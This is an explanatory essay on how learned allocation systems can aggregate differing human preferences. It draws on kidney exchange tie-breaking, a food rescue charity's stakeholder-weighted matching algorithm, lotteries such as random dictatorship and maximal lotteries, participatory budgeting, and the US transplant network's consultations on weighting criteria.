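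Measuring a system by its accuracy favours following the majority. If the developer scores the system by how often it matches a dispatcher's choice, one that always chooses the nearest pantry is right 60 per cent of the time. A system that copied the split by randomly choosing the nearest pantry in 60 per cent of cases would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. A developer who chooses the more accurate system therefore gets the one that never acts on the minority's view. Even a model that estimates the split correctly will ignore the minority's view if it always picks the option with the highest score.

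Following the majority can hurt both the people whose opinion never prevails, such as the four dispatchers, and the claimants who would have benefited from that opinion. The claimants usually have more to lose, and they may never have been asked. If 60 per cent of doctors would give a kidney to the lighter drinker of two otherwise equal patients, heavier drinkers would get the kidney in 40 per cent of such cases when each case goes to a random doctor, but in none under a single majority rule.

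### The case for majority rule

The old arrangement had drawbacks for the pantries too, because whether a needy pantry got bread depended on who answered the phone. A single rule treats similar cases the same way, and people can plan around it. Variation between decision-makers may protect a minority view, but to a claimant it can look like pure luck.

If the decision-makers must have one rule, there are good reasons to let the majority choose it. Everyone has an equal vote, and with two options, the result disappoints as few people as possible. A voting method that lets 40 people beat 60 without using chance must either give some people's votes extra weight or favour one option in advance. If it did neither, swapping the two options' supporters would swap the winner, so an option that won with 40 votes would lose with 60, which is absurd. Anyone who wants the minority to win must therefore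 justify the special treatment.

Majority rule is also simple. A pantry manager can check a count of votes, but few could check a neural network that weighs several thousand answers. The losers also know how to change the result. If the vote was 60 to 40, they have to persuade 11 people in the majority to switch.

That last advantage depends on holding another vote. The minority in an election can try again in a few years, but a trained system keeps applying an old majority's view until someone retrains it. The language models' policies didn't come from a vote of patients or doctors at all. *Who Gets the Kidney?* warns that a model which always gives a single answer can make that answer seem authoritative and harder to contest. It recommends that such systems show several defensible choices and how many people support each.

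### When the same people keep losing

Losing a vote is not in itself unfair. Suppose 100 people vote on 1,000 decisions, with 60 on the winning side each time. If the sides are random for each decision, nearly everyone will win between 550 and 650 times. People who lose today have good reason to accept the result, because the same rule will usually work in their favour. If instead the same 60 people always agree, they win all 1,000 decisions and the other 40 win none. The average person wins 600 times in both cases, so a developer who looks only at average satisfaction will not see the difference.

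Learned allocation systems tend towards the second pattern because they decide the same kind of question repeatedly. A parliament's coalitions can shift as it votes on schools one week and roads the next, but a food service's system mostly weighs distance against need. People who disagree about that trade-off will disagree in thousands of cases. In the repeated kidney surveys, most people held the same view across sessions.

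The complaint is strongest when the minority has a lot at stake and cannot leave or bargain. The head in the investment game was outnumbered three to one in every vote but could stop contributing, an option the clients of a remote pantry don't have. The complaint is also stronger when a compromise was available. A single kidney can go to only one patient, but a majority that takes all of a thousand food donations could have let some go to the neediest pantries with little loss to everyone else.

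Even a permanent minority is not always entitled to a share of the decisions. If 40 per cent of people are wrong about which pantry is closer, following them in 40 per cent of cases would waste petrol. If a tenth of respondents would deny kidneys to patients of a certain race, the system should never follow them. The argument from persistence applies to views that a reasonable person could hold about how to divide things, such as how much extra driving it is worth to reach a poorer neighbourhood. Someone has to judge which views qualify, and voting cannot settle that, because the majority could vote to exclude the views it dislikes.

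## Can one system serve several views at once?

A system that makes thousands of decisions can apply different views of fairness to different cases, using each view in rough proportion to how many people hold it. The clearest test so far comes from simulations of kidney exchange, which compared this approach with using a single set of scores for everyone.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who would give one but is not medically compatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. Suppose Ruth and Sam each have type B blood and a donor with type A, while Tom has type A blood and a donor with type B. Tom can swap donors with either Ruth or Sam. Either way, two people get a kidney and the third keeps waiting. Larger swaps can link three or four pairs in a ring. Surgeons do all the operations in a ring at the same time, so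 that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney.

Kidney exchanges in several countries use software to find the largest possible set of swaps, and often several sets are equally large. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) point out that the choice between patients like Ruth and Sam then depends on "details of the solver". They built a version that breaks these ties using people's moral judgements.

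The researchers first asked 100 online workers to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The workers listed age as acceptable 80 times and as unacceptable 10 times, but the first number is probably inflated because the instructions had used age as an example. They listed health behaviour, such as drinking, as acceptable 53 times, and health problems unrelated to the kidneys 44 times. Having dependants came next, with only 18, so the researchers kept the top three. Another 289 people then compared every pair of eight imaginary patients, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all 8,092 answers.

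| Patient | Fitted score | Evenly spaced score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
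| 70, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The adapted algorithm finds the largest number of transplants possible, then chooses the set of that size whose recipients have the highest total score. This means the scores can never reduce the number of transplants on a given day. In simulations of five years of matching, about 61.7 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. But with the scores, the highest-scoring type of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Almost all of this effect was on pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient, because other pairs usually found a match anyway.

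Freedman and colleagues also tried the evenly spaced scores, which keep the order but make the gaps tiny, and the results hardly changed. This makes sense because the higher score wins a tie between two patients, however small the gap. Gap size matters only when the tied sets differ by more than one patient. For example, the fitted scores favour saving the first and last patients in the table over the second and third (1.003 against 0.339), while the evenly spaced scores favour the second and third (1.997 against 1.993). Such cases apparently had little effect on the overall results.

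If only the order matters, a minority that would order the patients differently has almost no influence. Suppose Sam is the second patient in the table and Ruth is the third. The fitted scores imply that about 70 per cent of answers would favour Sam and 30 per cent Ruth, but the algorithm chooses Sam every time.

### A different view for each pair

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same survey answers but replaced the single set of scores with a distribution of preference vectors. In this model, which economists developed to study how consumers choose between products, a person scores a patient by the formula

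score = b_1 × (is 30) + b_2 × (rarely drinks) + b_3 × (has had no cancer) + random error

where each item in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if not. The weights b_1, b_2 and b_3 vary from person to person along a bell curve, and fitting the model means finding the centre and spread of that curve. Each time a new pair joins the exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights from the curve and uses it to score everyone who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights represent a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor's own wishes. As before, the scores only break ties.

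Freedman measured success by how the drawn weights ranked the type of patient who received each kidney, from 1 (first) to 8 (last). Over 50 simulation runs, the median of the runs' average ranks was 3.24 with drawn weights, 3.66 with one set of scores and 4.06 with no scores. About 62 per cent of patients found a match in each case.

This comparison favours the new algorithm, because the algorithm chooses using the same weights that define a good rank. A more neutral test would judge each decision by the view of a separately drawn person. The single set of scores would then probably do better on average, for the same reason that always choosing the nearest pantry matched the dispatchers more often than copying their split did. In the tie between Ruth and Sam, always choosing Sam would satisfy a randomly chosen judge 70 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for a 70/30 draw. The argument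 for drawing weights is therefore that it gives the minority some of the decisions, even though it would probably please fewer people overall.

The algorithm's formulas can also produce an odd result. The algorithm draws separate weights for each donor's kidney, then adds the scores of the kidneys in a swap. Suppose Ruth scores 0.6 and Sam 0.5 under the weights for Tom's donor, while Tom scores 0.3 under the weights for Ruth's donor and 0.5 under those for Sam's. The swap with Ruth then scores 0.9 and the swap with Sam scores 1.0, so Sam gets the kidney. Yet Tom gets a kidney either way, and the only drawn view that compares Ruth with Sam favours Ruth. A designer could avoid this by drawing one set of weights for each matching round and using it for every pair.

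Some of the variety is also artificial. People do not always answer the same kidney question the same way, and the model separates this noise from lasting differences between people. But the algorithm then adds random error back into the scores it uses. It can also draw weights from the tail of the distribution that do not match any respondent's. Using the weights fitted to a real respondent would avoid the second problem, provided that person had answered enough questions.

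### Random dictatorship and maximal lotteries

The simplest rule of this kind is *random dictatorship*, which draws one person at random and follows that person's view. If 30 per cent of people favour Ruth, she has a 30 per cent chance. People have no reason to lie, because a person's answer matters only if that person is drawn, and then it decides the result. Work by Allan Gibbard in 1977 implies that random dictatorships are the only rules that nobody can manipulate by lying and that never choose an option when everyone prefers another (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*). Gibbard's earlier result, which left only ordinary dictatorship, applied to rules that don't use chance.

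Voters have to trust the draw. *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) notes that a voter whose favourite loses may have little choice but to believe the organiser.

One proposal is a game in which every voter also submits a whole number, and the numbers are combined with modular (clock-style) arithmetic to choose one voter. If at least two people pick their numbers at random, no single person can influence which voter is chosen.

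Unlike random dictatorship, which uses only people's first choices, *maximal lotteries* use the head-to-head votes. In the cyclic vote on food policies, equal shares (E) beat need first (N) by 30 votes, N beat shortest routes (S) by 50, and S beat E by 20. In a three-way cycle, a maximal lottery gives each option a chance proportional to the margin between the other two, so E gets 50 per cent, S 30 and N 20.

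We can check this by comparing the lottery with always choosing N. The lottery picks E half the time, which beats N by 30, and S 30 per cent of the time, which loses to N by 50. The average margin is 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 0. The average margins against E and S are also 0. So no policy beats the lottery on average, whereas each policy in the cycle loses to another.

Maximal lotteries also handle copies well. Listing equal shares twice, for Mondays and for Tuesdays, made it win under the Borda rule, but a maximal lottery would still give it 50 per cent in total, all of it to the Monday version that everyone slightly prefers. Brandl and colleagues prove that only maximal lotteries combine this property with a second one, that any lottery two separate groups would each accept would also be accepted by the two groups together. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends the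 proof to groups with a finite number of voters. Halpern and colleagues add that options that are almost copies can still change the lottery. They also identify maximal lotteries as the rule that reaches the limit on guaranteed benefit when each person answers one question.

However, a maximal lottery involves chance only when no option beats every other head-to-head. With two patients and a 51/49 split, it always chooses the majority's patient, so a lasting minority never gets its choice.

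### Proportionality from pooled comparisons

A developer whose only data are pooled pairwise comparisons cannot run a random dictatorship, because the data do not show how many people rank each option first. Suppose half the respondents rank the food policies E, N, S and the other half rank them S, N, E. Every comparison is a 50/50 tie, and N is nobody's favourite. If instead half rank them N, E, S and the other half rank them S, E, N, every comparison is still a tie, but N is the favourite of half the respondents.

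Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work around this in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* by using an upper limit on each option's share of first choices. If 60 per cent of people prefer some rival to an option, at most 40 per cent can have that option as their favourite, so the limit comes from the option's worst head-to-head result. The method gives each option a chance of being chosen in proportion to its limit. In the first food vote, the limits are 40 per cent for E, 60 for N and 35 for S. These add up to 135, so E's chance is 40/135, or about 30 per cent.

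The three rules give these chances in the two food votes (calculated here):

| Rule | First vote: E / N / S | Cyclic vote: E / N / S |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 40% / 25% / 35% | 40% / 35% / 25% |
| Maximal lottery | 0% / 100% / 0% | 50% / 20% / 30% |
| Method of Kim and colleagues | 30% / 44% / 26% | 40% / 35% / 25% |

In the first vote, N is the compromise that nobody ranks last. Random dictatorship gives N the lowest chance of the three policies, while the maximal lottery always chooses it. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can always choose the head-to-head winner and also guarantee each group's favourite a chance in some proportion to the group's size. Their method has a setting that moves it gradually from guaranteeing those proportional chances to choosing the head-to-head winner.

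One test of this method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At the most proportional setting, each group's favourite film had on average at least 49 per cent of the chance that strict proportionality would give it. The standard method gave at least one group's favourite no chance, but its choices beat a randomly chosen film in 78 per cent of comparisons, against 60 per cent for the proportional setting. With language models, the most proportional setting was barely more proportional than a standard method in two of three tests, and less proportional in the third.

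### Taking turns

A system can also share out decisions by keeping a record of whose views have prevailed, instead of drawing lots. AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024), which summarises research by Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Dominik Peters, gives the example of friends who choose an activity ten times. If 70 per cent always want golf and 30 per cent always want a film, they should play golf seven times and see three films.

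Real groups are less tidy, because people who agree about one case may disagree about the next. The researchers therefore define what a group deserves by how often its members agree:

decisions deserved = (group's share of the voters) × (number of rounds in which its members agree), rounded down

If two of five friends agree in three rounds, they deserve 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 decisions, which rounds down to one. In the weaker version of the guarantee, that many decisions must each have the approval of at least one group member, who may differ from one decision to the next. In the stronger version, a single member must approve of that many decisions. A system that knows every case in advance can meet the stronger version. A kidney exchange does not know which patients will arrive next month, and the researchers' method for that situation meets only the weaker version.

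They also tested the idea on the Moral Machine data. Each visitor had given too few answers to be modelled individually, so the researchers treated each country as one voter. A single model trained on everyone's answers behaved much like a majority vote in every round. Separate models combined by a proportional rule spread satisfaction more evenly across countries but slightly lowered the average. The test provides little evidence about minorities within a country, because the researchers had already merged each country's answers.

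Taking turns makes the minority's share more reliable than drawing lots does. Suppose 30 per cent of people hold a view and there are ten ties. With random draws, there is a 3 per cent chance that the view decides none of them. Taking turns, with a record of which view decided each earlier tie, can guarantee that it decides three. But if the sequence is predictable, a hospital might delay registering a patient until a more favourable view is due.

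### Sharing a budget

When the good is divisible, a system can give each view a share of it. Brandl and colleagues note that the chances in a lottery can also represent shares of time or money. Instead of holding its 50/20/30 lottery, a food service could divide its vans' hours among the three policies in those proportions.

Some Swiss and Polish cities have used the Method of Equal Shares to divide public money. Each voter gets an equal part of the budget, and a project goes ahead only if its supporters have enough left to pay for it. Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100,000 francs, and every project costs 10,000. Seven voters support one list of ten projects, and the other three support a different list. If the city funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, the seven voters get all ten of their projects. Under Equal Shares, they have 70,000 francs and get seven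 projects, while the other three voters have 30,000 and get three.

In general, supporters pay according to how much they value a project. The rule looks for the price q at which

cost of project = Σ_i min(q × u_i, b_i)

where u_i is how much voter i values the project and b_i is what the voter has left. It funds the project with the lowest q, subtracts the payments and repeats.

*Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how a committee of 38 residents in Winterthur, Switzerland, used an adapted version of the Method of Equal Shares in 2025 to divide 378,901 francs among 43 of 121 proposed cultural projects. Half of the budget followed members' individual votes. The other half followed the judgments of small groups, each of which assessed projects by one criterion that the committee had chosen, such as support for newcomers. The committee also chose the split itself, after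 members proposed shares for the groups that ranged from 20 to 80 per cent and averaged close to 50.

Every project came with a receipt that showed who had paid for it. For example, a puppet theatre that planned to tour the neighbourhoods by bicycle got 14,893 francs, and neither the individual votes nor the group votes would have been enough alone.

If the city had funded the projects with the most points, it would have paid for 35 using the individual votes or 33 using the group votes. Equal Shares funded more, but this does not prove that more views had influence, because the method favours cheaper projects and also combined both kinds of vote. Yang and Scheurer acknowledge that whether the adapted version is strictly proportional is debatable, since the criteria have unequal budgets. In a survey afterwards, 30 of 32 respondents were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their opportunities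 to take part. One wrote, "I was clearly in the minority with my priorities", but was still content. Several did not understand how the method worked. About a third said that the method had influenced their votes, and some had withheld points from projects that already had strong support from the groups. This was sensible, but it means that the votes did not simply reflect what people thought best.

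### When a compromise exists

Giving each view its turn can be wasteful if everyone would accept a compromise. Suppose 60 per cent of people want the shortest routes and 40 per cent want the people in greatest need served first. Each side rates its own policy 1, the other side's 0 and a mixed policy 0.8. A random dictatorship never chooses the mixed policy, because it is nobody's favourite. The majority therefore gets 0.6 on average and the minority 0.4, whereas the mixed policy would give both 0.8.

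Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, describe two voting methods that use chance but still find such compromises. One of them, the Nash Lottery, chooses the probabilities p_x that maximise

Σ_i log(Σ_x r_ix p_x)

where r_ix is person i's rating of option x. The inner sum is what the person can expect from the lottery. Because of the logarithm, a small gain for someone who expects little counts for more than the same gain for someone who expects a lot. In this example, the mixed policy wins for certain, and it would do so as long as everyone rated it at least 0.6. Below that, the majority would do better with a 60 per cent chance of its favourite. If there is no compromise, the two sides' policies get chances of 60 and 40 per cent.

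The other method, MaxParC, lets people say they will approve a compromise if enough others do. Someone who rates an option 70 approves it if more than 30 per cent of voters do. The method then draws one ballot and, among the options that voter approves, chooses the one with the most approvals overall. An option that everyone rates above zero can therefore be certain to win.

Heitzig and Simmons compared these methods with eight others in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. On a scale where a voter's least preferred option counts as 0 and their favourite as 100, average satisfaction was about 67 under most majority methods, 61 under the two new ones and 57 under random dictatorship. Proportional influence therefore lowered average satisfaction, but compromise recovered some of the loss. The simulated voters usually preferred the majority methods' results, as expected, since most voters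 are in the majority.

Ruth and Sam cannot share a kidney, but people can compromise on how much drinking should count. An exchange could let people rate several sets of weights, including moderate ones, and draw lots only if none had broad support.

### Rare views

Freedman observes that her algorithm sometimes draws weights that rank patients very differently from how most people would. In an exchange with 1,000 ties, a view that 1 per cent of people hold would decide about ten of them. That might be acceptable if the view is that a patient's drinking should not count, but not if it is that women should come last.

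Limiting what the views can decide offers some protection. In both kidney studies, the scores only break ties, so even a bizarre view can't reduce the number of transplants the exchange finds that day. The views also cover only age, drinking and cancer, because Freedman and colleagues left out attributes such as race, which most people in the first survey did not consider acceptable. A designer could also ignore views below a minimum level of support, but this would exclude reasonable views held by small minorities too. As with voting, the draw cannot determine which views to exclude.

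### Luck and equal claims

Chance also means that similar patients can fare differently. Of two patients like Ruth, each competing with a patient like Sam in the same week, one might get a kidney and the other might not, only because the algorithm drew different weights.

The alternative to a draw may be just as arbitrary, because without scores the result depends on how someone wrote the software. A draw at least has known odds, which are the same for every patient with the same characteristics. The exchange can publish those odds and let outsiders check the draws.

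There is also a positive argument for lotteries when claims are equal, and Diamond relied on it in his objection to Harsanyi. A rule that always picks the same one of two patients gives the other no chance, for no reason. Brandl and colleagues similarly argue that when two options tie exactly in a vote, the only fair way to choose between them is at random. Many participants in the earlier kidney survey seem to have agreed, since they chose to flip a coin when they could.

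This argument supports equal chances, but drawing a view usually gives unequal ones. Ruth gets a 30 per cent chance and Sam gets 70. If their claims are equal, Ruth should have 50 per cent, and if Sam's claim is stronger, it is not obvious why Ruth should have any chance. The best reply is that people disagree about which claim is stronger and nobody has shown that either side is wrong. Under a single set of scores, the 30 per cent who favour Ruth have no effect on the result, and patients like her lose every tie with patients like Sam. A draw gives those patients some chance for as long as the disagreement lasts. But Sam can still object that he lost although most people thought he should win, and that it doesn't help him if someone like him wins next week.

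### One decision or many

Over many decisions, the people whose views the system represents can expect luck to even out. If 30 per cent of people hold a view and there are 1,000 ties, random draws will nearly always settle between 270 and 330 of them according to that view, whereas a single draw would either follow it or ignore it. Brandl and colleagues therefore think lotteries best suit frequent decisions, such as where a group of colleagues should have lunch. Heitzig and Simmons remark that few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should rule the household, but that tossing one for each of their many everyday decisions would be better.

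Kidney exchange breaks ties repeatedly, but a patient who loses one may not live to see another. Proportionality over time is therefore fair to the people who hold the views, but not necessarily to the patients. A patient can reasonably ask for a fair chance in the decision that affects them, and a random draw for each tie provides this better than a rota does.

If the exchange used a single draw to set a permanent policy, such as whether it may consider drinking at all, it could bind every future patient to a view that few people hold. A vote or a negotiated compromise is easier to defend for that choice, and the exchange could still use draws to break the ties that the policy leaves open.

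## Who belongs to the group, and how much should each voice count?

A vote, a random draw and a negotiated compromise all require a list of who may take part and a weight for each person. Equal weights are also a choice, and the designer has to make it before applying any aggregation rule. Voting on the list doesn't settle who belongs on it, because somebody must first decide who gets to vote.

When Lee and colleagues built the matching algorithm for 412 Food Rescue, they gave stakeholders' votes unequal weights and let the stakeholders set those weights.

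### How the food service set its weights

Three employees, six donors, eight people from charities that receive food and six volunteers took part (Procaccia, *Social Choice and AI*, 2026). One couple answered together and counted as a single volunteer. For every donation, each participant's model ranked the charities that could take it, and a Borda count combined the rankings.

Lee and colleagues asked participants whether everyone's opinion should count equally. All but one said that it should depend on a person's role. The researchers averaged the weights that participants suggested, then split each group's share evenly among its members (the last two columns are calculated here):

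| Group | Participants | Group's share of the vote | Share per participant | Group's share if all 23 counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3 | 46% | 15.3% | 13% |
| Charities | 8 | 24% | 3.0% | 35% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% | 26% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% | 26% |

One employee therefore had about as much influence as five people from charities. Suppose the employees and donors want to send a carload of bread to the nearer of two pantries, and the charities and volunteers want to send it to the needier one. With these weights, the nearer pantry wins by 57 to 43. With one vote per participant, the needier pantry wins by 14 to 9. With one vote per group, the two pantries tie.

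Thirteen of 15 participants gave employees the largest share, and at least ten of those thirteen were not employees, so the employees did not impose this arrangement. Participants reasoned that employees run the operation and know the whole system. Nearly everyone, including the donors themselves, gave donors the smallest share or one tied for smallest, because donors have no part in the process after the food leaves their doors.

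The weights given to each group mattered because the groups wanted different things. The employees' models gave much more weight to travel time and the weeks since a charity's last donation than to anything else. The other groups weighted need, distance and past donations more evenly. One volunteer cared most about poverty, income and access to food, and found that the staff did not weight these heavily. She still called the algorithm fair because many people had made it, but she trusted the organisation less than before.

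The employees also had more power than their 46 per cent share, because a dispatcher made the final choice. The prototype showed the dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked charities and how each stakeholder group had ranked them. Almost all participants liked having a person in charge, since a dispatcher may know things that are missing from the models. One employee said she might use the other groups' rankings to break a tie between similar charities.

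### The algorithm against the dispatchers

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the service had handled over five months in 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per charity | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one charity | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the less-served half of charities | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 = all equal, 100 = one charity gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
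| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread food more evenly, sent more of it to poor areas and still shortened the typical trip. This was possible because the dispatchers had not been systematically sacrificing fairness to shorten trips. Lee and colleagues attribute the skew partly to memory, since dispatchers tended to pick charities they had recently used.

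We can learn little from these results about whether the stakeholders' votes were necessary. A program that chose charities at random had a Gini index of 32, so donations can be spread evenly without asking anyone's opinion. One sensible designer might also have written a formula that did as well on distance and poverty. Lee and colleagues report results for only one set of weights, so the test does not show how much the 46 per cent mattered. The test was also a simulation, which left out charities that were closed or did not take that type of food but did not account for open charities turning a donation down.

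The participants' reactions are better evidence for consulting people. Everyone interviewed at the end said that including several groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight came to see the organisation more favourably or with more sympathy, some because they had found the decisions hard themselves. But these participants had stayed with the project for up to a year, and charities and clients who only receive the decisions might react differently.

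### What the software does today

412 Food Rescue created Food Rescue Hero, a platform that 25 organisations in North America now use, with some 63,000 volunteers, according to Food Rescue Hero's *A Milestone and a Movement* (2026). A tool in the platform suggests charities to dispatchers. It grew out of work with Min Kyung Lee, who led the original study, but the published account, Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, does not describe a vote among stakeholders' models.

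The tool removes charities that are closed or cannot take the food, then ranks the rest higher if they are close to the donor or have not had a donation for a while. A dispatcher decides which charity receives the food. Distance and time since the last donation were the two factors emphasised in the employees' models. Food insecurity, which the concerned volunteer wanted to count for more, is not in the ranking because the data do not cover every area where the platform operates. The missing data may be hard to obtain, since the US Department of Agriculture ended its annual report on hunger in 2025.

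So the staff's priorities seem to have prevailed, although Food Rescue Hero attributes this to missing data, not to a decision about whose view should count. The simpler tool may still have helped. Hannah Ridge, who works for the platform, reports that sites in the lowest quarter for deliveries have received twice as many since the tool's launch. Some of these sites would probably have recovered anyway, because charities tend to do better after an unusually bad spell.

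### Reasons for giving someone a say

Participants explained their weights by citing what people know, what they do and how the decisions affect them. These reasons support different lists of voters.

If people should have more say the more a decision affects them, the food service's clients should have the most, yet none of them had a model. Donors should have the least, because they lose nothing whichever pantry gets the bread. For kidneys, patients on the waiting list have by far the most at stake, but the kidney surveys described earlier were mostly of online workers. However, patients and clients stand to receive what is being allocated, so they have a reason to answer in their own interest. Who is affected can also depend on the decision. A family in a district with no partner charity is unaffected by how the service ranks its partners, but would be affected if the service looked for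 a partner there.

Giving more weight to people who contribute would favour donors and volunteers and leave clients without a say. It has a practical justification, because volunteers who dislike the routes can stop driving, and then there is no food to allocate. But a cap on driving time might keep them willing without giving them a fifth of the vote on every other question. In the kidney case, past donors strongly deserve gratitude, and many people would put them first if they later needed a kidney themselves. It does not follow that they should have extra votes on how to rank everyone else.

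Expertise is a good reason to trust someone about facts. A dispatcher knows which pantry has a refrigerator, and a transplant doctor can estimate how long a kidney will last. Neither is an expert on how many extra minutes of driving are justified to reach a poorer neighbourhood. A designer could let experts supply the facts about each option and let a wider group set the weights. The two can't be fully separated, since an employee who weights travel time heavily may know from experience that long drives make volunteers quit. Even so, much of what participants said in favour of the staff's 46 per cent concerned knowledge of operations, which is a better reason for giving staff control of the facts than of the trade-offs.

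Citizenship is a better basis for having a say in how kidneys are allocated than in how donated food is. US law governs organ allocation, and almost anyone may one day need an organ or donate one after death. Most citizens do not know whether they will, which puts them close to the position of Harsanyi's impartial observer. The online workers in the kidney surveys could represent the public in this respect, but they had signed up to a platform to earn money, so they were not a random sample of the public. 412 Food Rescue is a private charity, and a resident who neither gives nor receives food has a weaker claim to direct it.

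Giving each member one vote avoids ranking people by importance, but it doesn't settle who the members are or what counts as one member. Lee and colleagues gave equal votes to a pantry with 500 clients a month, an after-school programme with 20, and an animal shelter. Weighting charities by their number of human clients would have given the large pantry 43 per cent of the charities' vote, although only 5 per cent of people in the area it serves live in poverty.

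None of these principles alone gives a sensible list in both cases. Being affected seems the best reason to give someone a say, but a group chosen this way needs some protection against its members' self-interest. Including unaffected citizens can provide that protection.

### When different respondents give different answers

The choice of voters matters more when groups give different answers. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) describes a test of whether they do, using online comments. Annotators compared two comments that mentioned different social groups and judged how a moderator should treat one relative to the other. Their judgements differed with age, politics, education and whether they were LGBTQ+, and the paper also reports differences by race. Models trained on different groups' answers differed in accuracy on the same test set.

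The annotators also guessed how the average American would answer, and these guesses varied with the annotators' own characteristics too. The same problem could affect any system that asks one group to speak for another, as the food service did when charity staff represented their clients.

In a study of comment moderation, giving each demographic group's model an equal vote predicted several subgroups' answers better than training one model on all the answers. Dividing scarce goods such as food or kidneys is a different task, so the gaps could be larger or smaller there. Still, the study shows that developers who recruit whoever is available may be determining the result without knowing it.

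### How the US transplant network consulted people

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating organs from deceased donors in the United States, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). It has been planning a system called *continuous distribution*, which combines all the criteria into one score for each patient. The older approach sorts patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle on the map. A single score requires weights, so the OPTN asked people how much each criterion should count.

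*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports how 431 people compared pairs of criteria. The eight criteria included medical urgency, time on the waiting list, being under 18 and having donated an organ. For each pair, they rated how much more important one was than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). The OPTN then turned these ratings into weights.

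Anyone could take part through the OPTN's website, but 65 per cent of respondents worked at transplant hospitals and another 25 per cent were other professionals. The patient group made up 10 per cent, and most of its members were transplant recipients or their relatives. The general public and others made up 1 per cent, or about four people.

Larkin notes that the overall ratings lean towards the views of hospital professionals, and also gives ratings in which the six groups count equally. But equal weighting makes each member of the public count for about 65 times as much as a hospital professional, so the opinions of about four people make up a sixth of the result. Better recruitment would have helped more than either set of weights, because weighting cannot recover the views of people who did not answer.

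The respondents ranked medical urgency first overall and being near the donor hospital last. They were split on whether to favor children or past living donors. In many other comparisons, disagreement within the groups produced a moderate preference or an even balance. As with averaged preference vectors, an even balance may come from two camps with firm, opposing views.

In some comments, knowledge was hard to separate from self-interest. One respondent wanted priority for patients who are hard to match, and explained, "I should know as I am one". That person understands the problem better than most people and also stands to gain. Another, who had donated an organ, said that lowering donors' priority would break a promise. A designer should consider that moral argument even if the person making it benefits.

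Larkin stresses that the exercise was not a public opinion survey. The results were advice to the OPTN's kidney committee, which also had to follow the law and could set different priorities. The OPTN (2025) later reported that focus groups with patients and organ procurement organisations had also informed the work. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a simulator that researchers gave the committee. It cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds, so members could compare thousands of policies on a website. This let them judge weights by their effects on patients, which is probably more informative than judging how important a criterion sounds. The researchers built the website for the committee, not for the 431 survey respondents.

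### Where the policy stands in 2026

The new kidney policy is on hold because HRSA announced a pause in all new work on continuous distribution in July 2025 (*Modernization in Action*, 2025). HRSA wanted the OPTN to deal first with organs that go to patients out of sequence, past others higher on the list. The main reason, according to Lynch's *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets* (2025), was a shortage of money and staff time for several urgent problems. Before work resumes, HRSA wants a plan to correct out-of-sequence allocation of lungs and a plan to monitor the next organ to adopt the system. The pause was still in force in January 2026, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026).

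This order of work makes sense because if hospitals and procurement organisations often skip the list, a patient's place on it matters less, and so do the opinions of everyone who helped set the weights.

Lungs are already allocated by a continuous score, and a recent change to it shows that consultation may do little to bind the people in charge. In November 2025, after an HRSA directive about inequities in allocation, the OPTN's Board changed the lung policy by emergency action, with public comment to follow (OPTN, 2026). The new scores are now in effect. In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, wrote to HRSA and the OPTN on behalf of several patient organisations to ask for an explanation. The foundation notes that the OPTN's own lung committee had voted unanimously against changing the points.

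An emergency can justify acting before a consultation, and experts and patients can be wrong about what is fair. But people who comment after a policy has taken effect must persuade officials to reverse a decision, which is harder than influencing one that is still open.

### People who cannot answer

The earlier interviews that supplied the models' features included some of the food service's clients. Clients may have influenced which features the models used, but not how much each feature counted. Their unfamiliarity with the operation is a stronger reason not to ask them about routes than not to ask how much priority a neighbourhood without a grocery shop should have, which they may understand better than anyone.

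Including clients could have changed decisions. Suppose they had joined as a fifth group with 20 per cent of the vote, the other groups' shares had shrunk in proportion, and clients had preferred the needier pantry in the earlier example. The nearer pantry's 57 to 43 win would have become a 54 to 46 win for the needier one. Any client share above about 12 per cent would have reversed the result.

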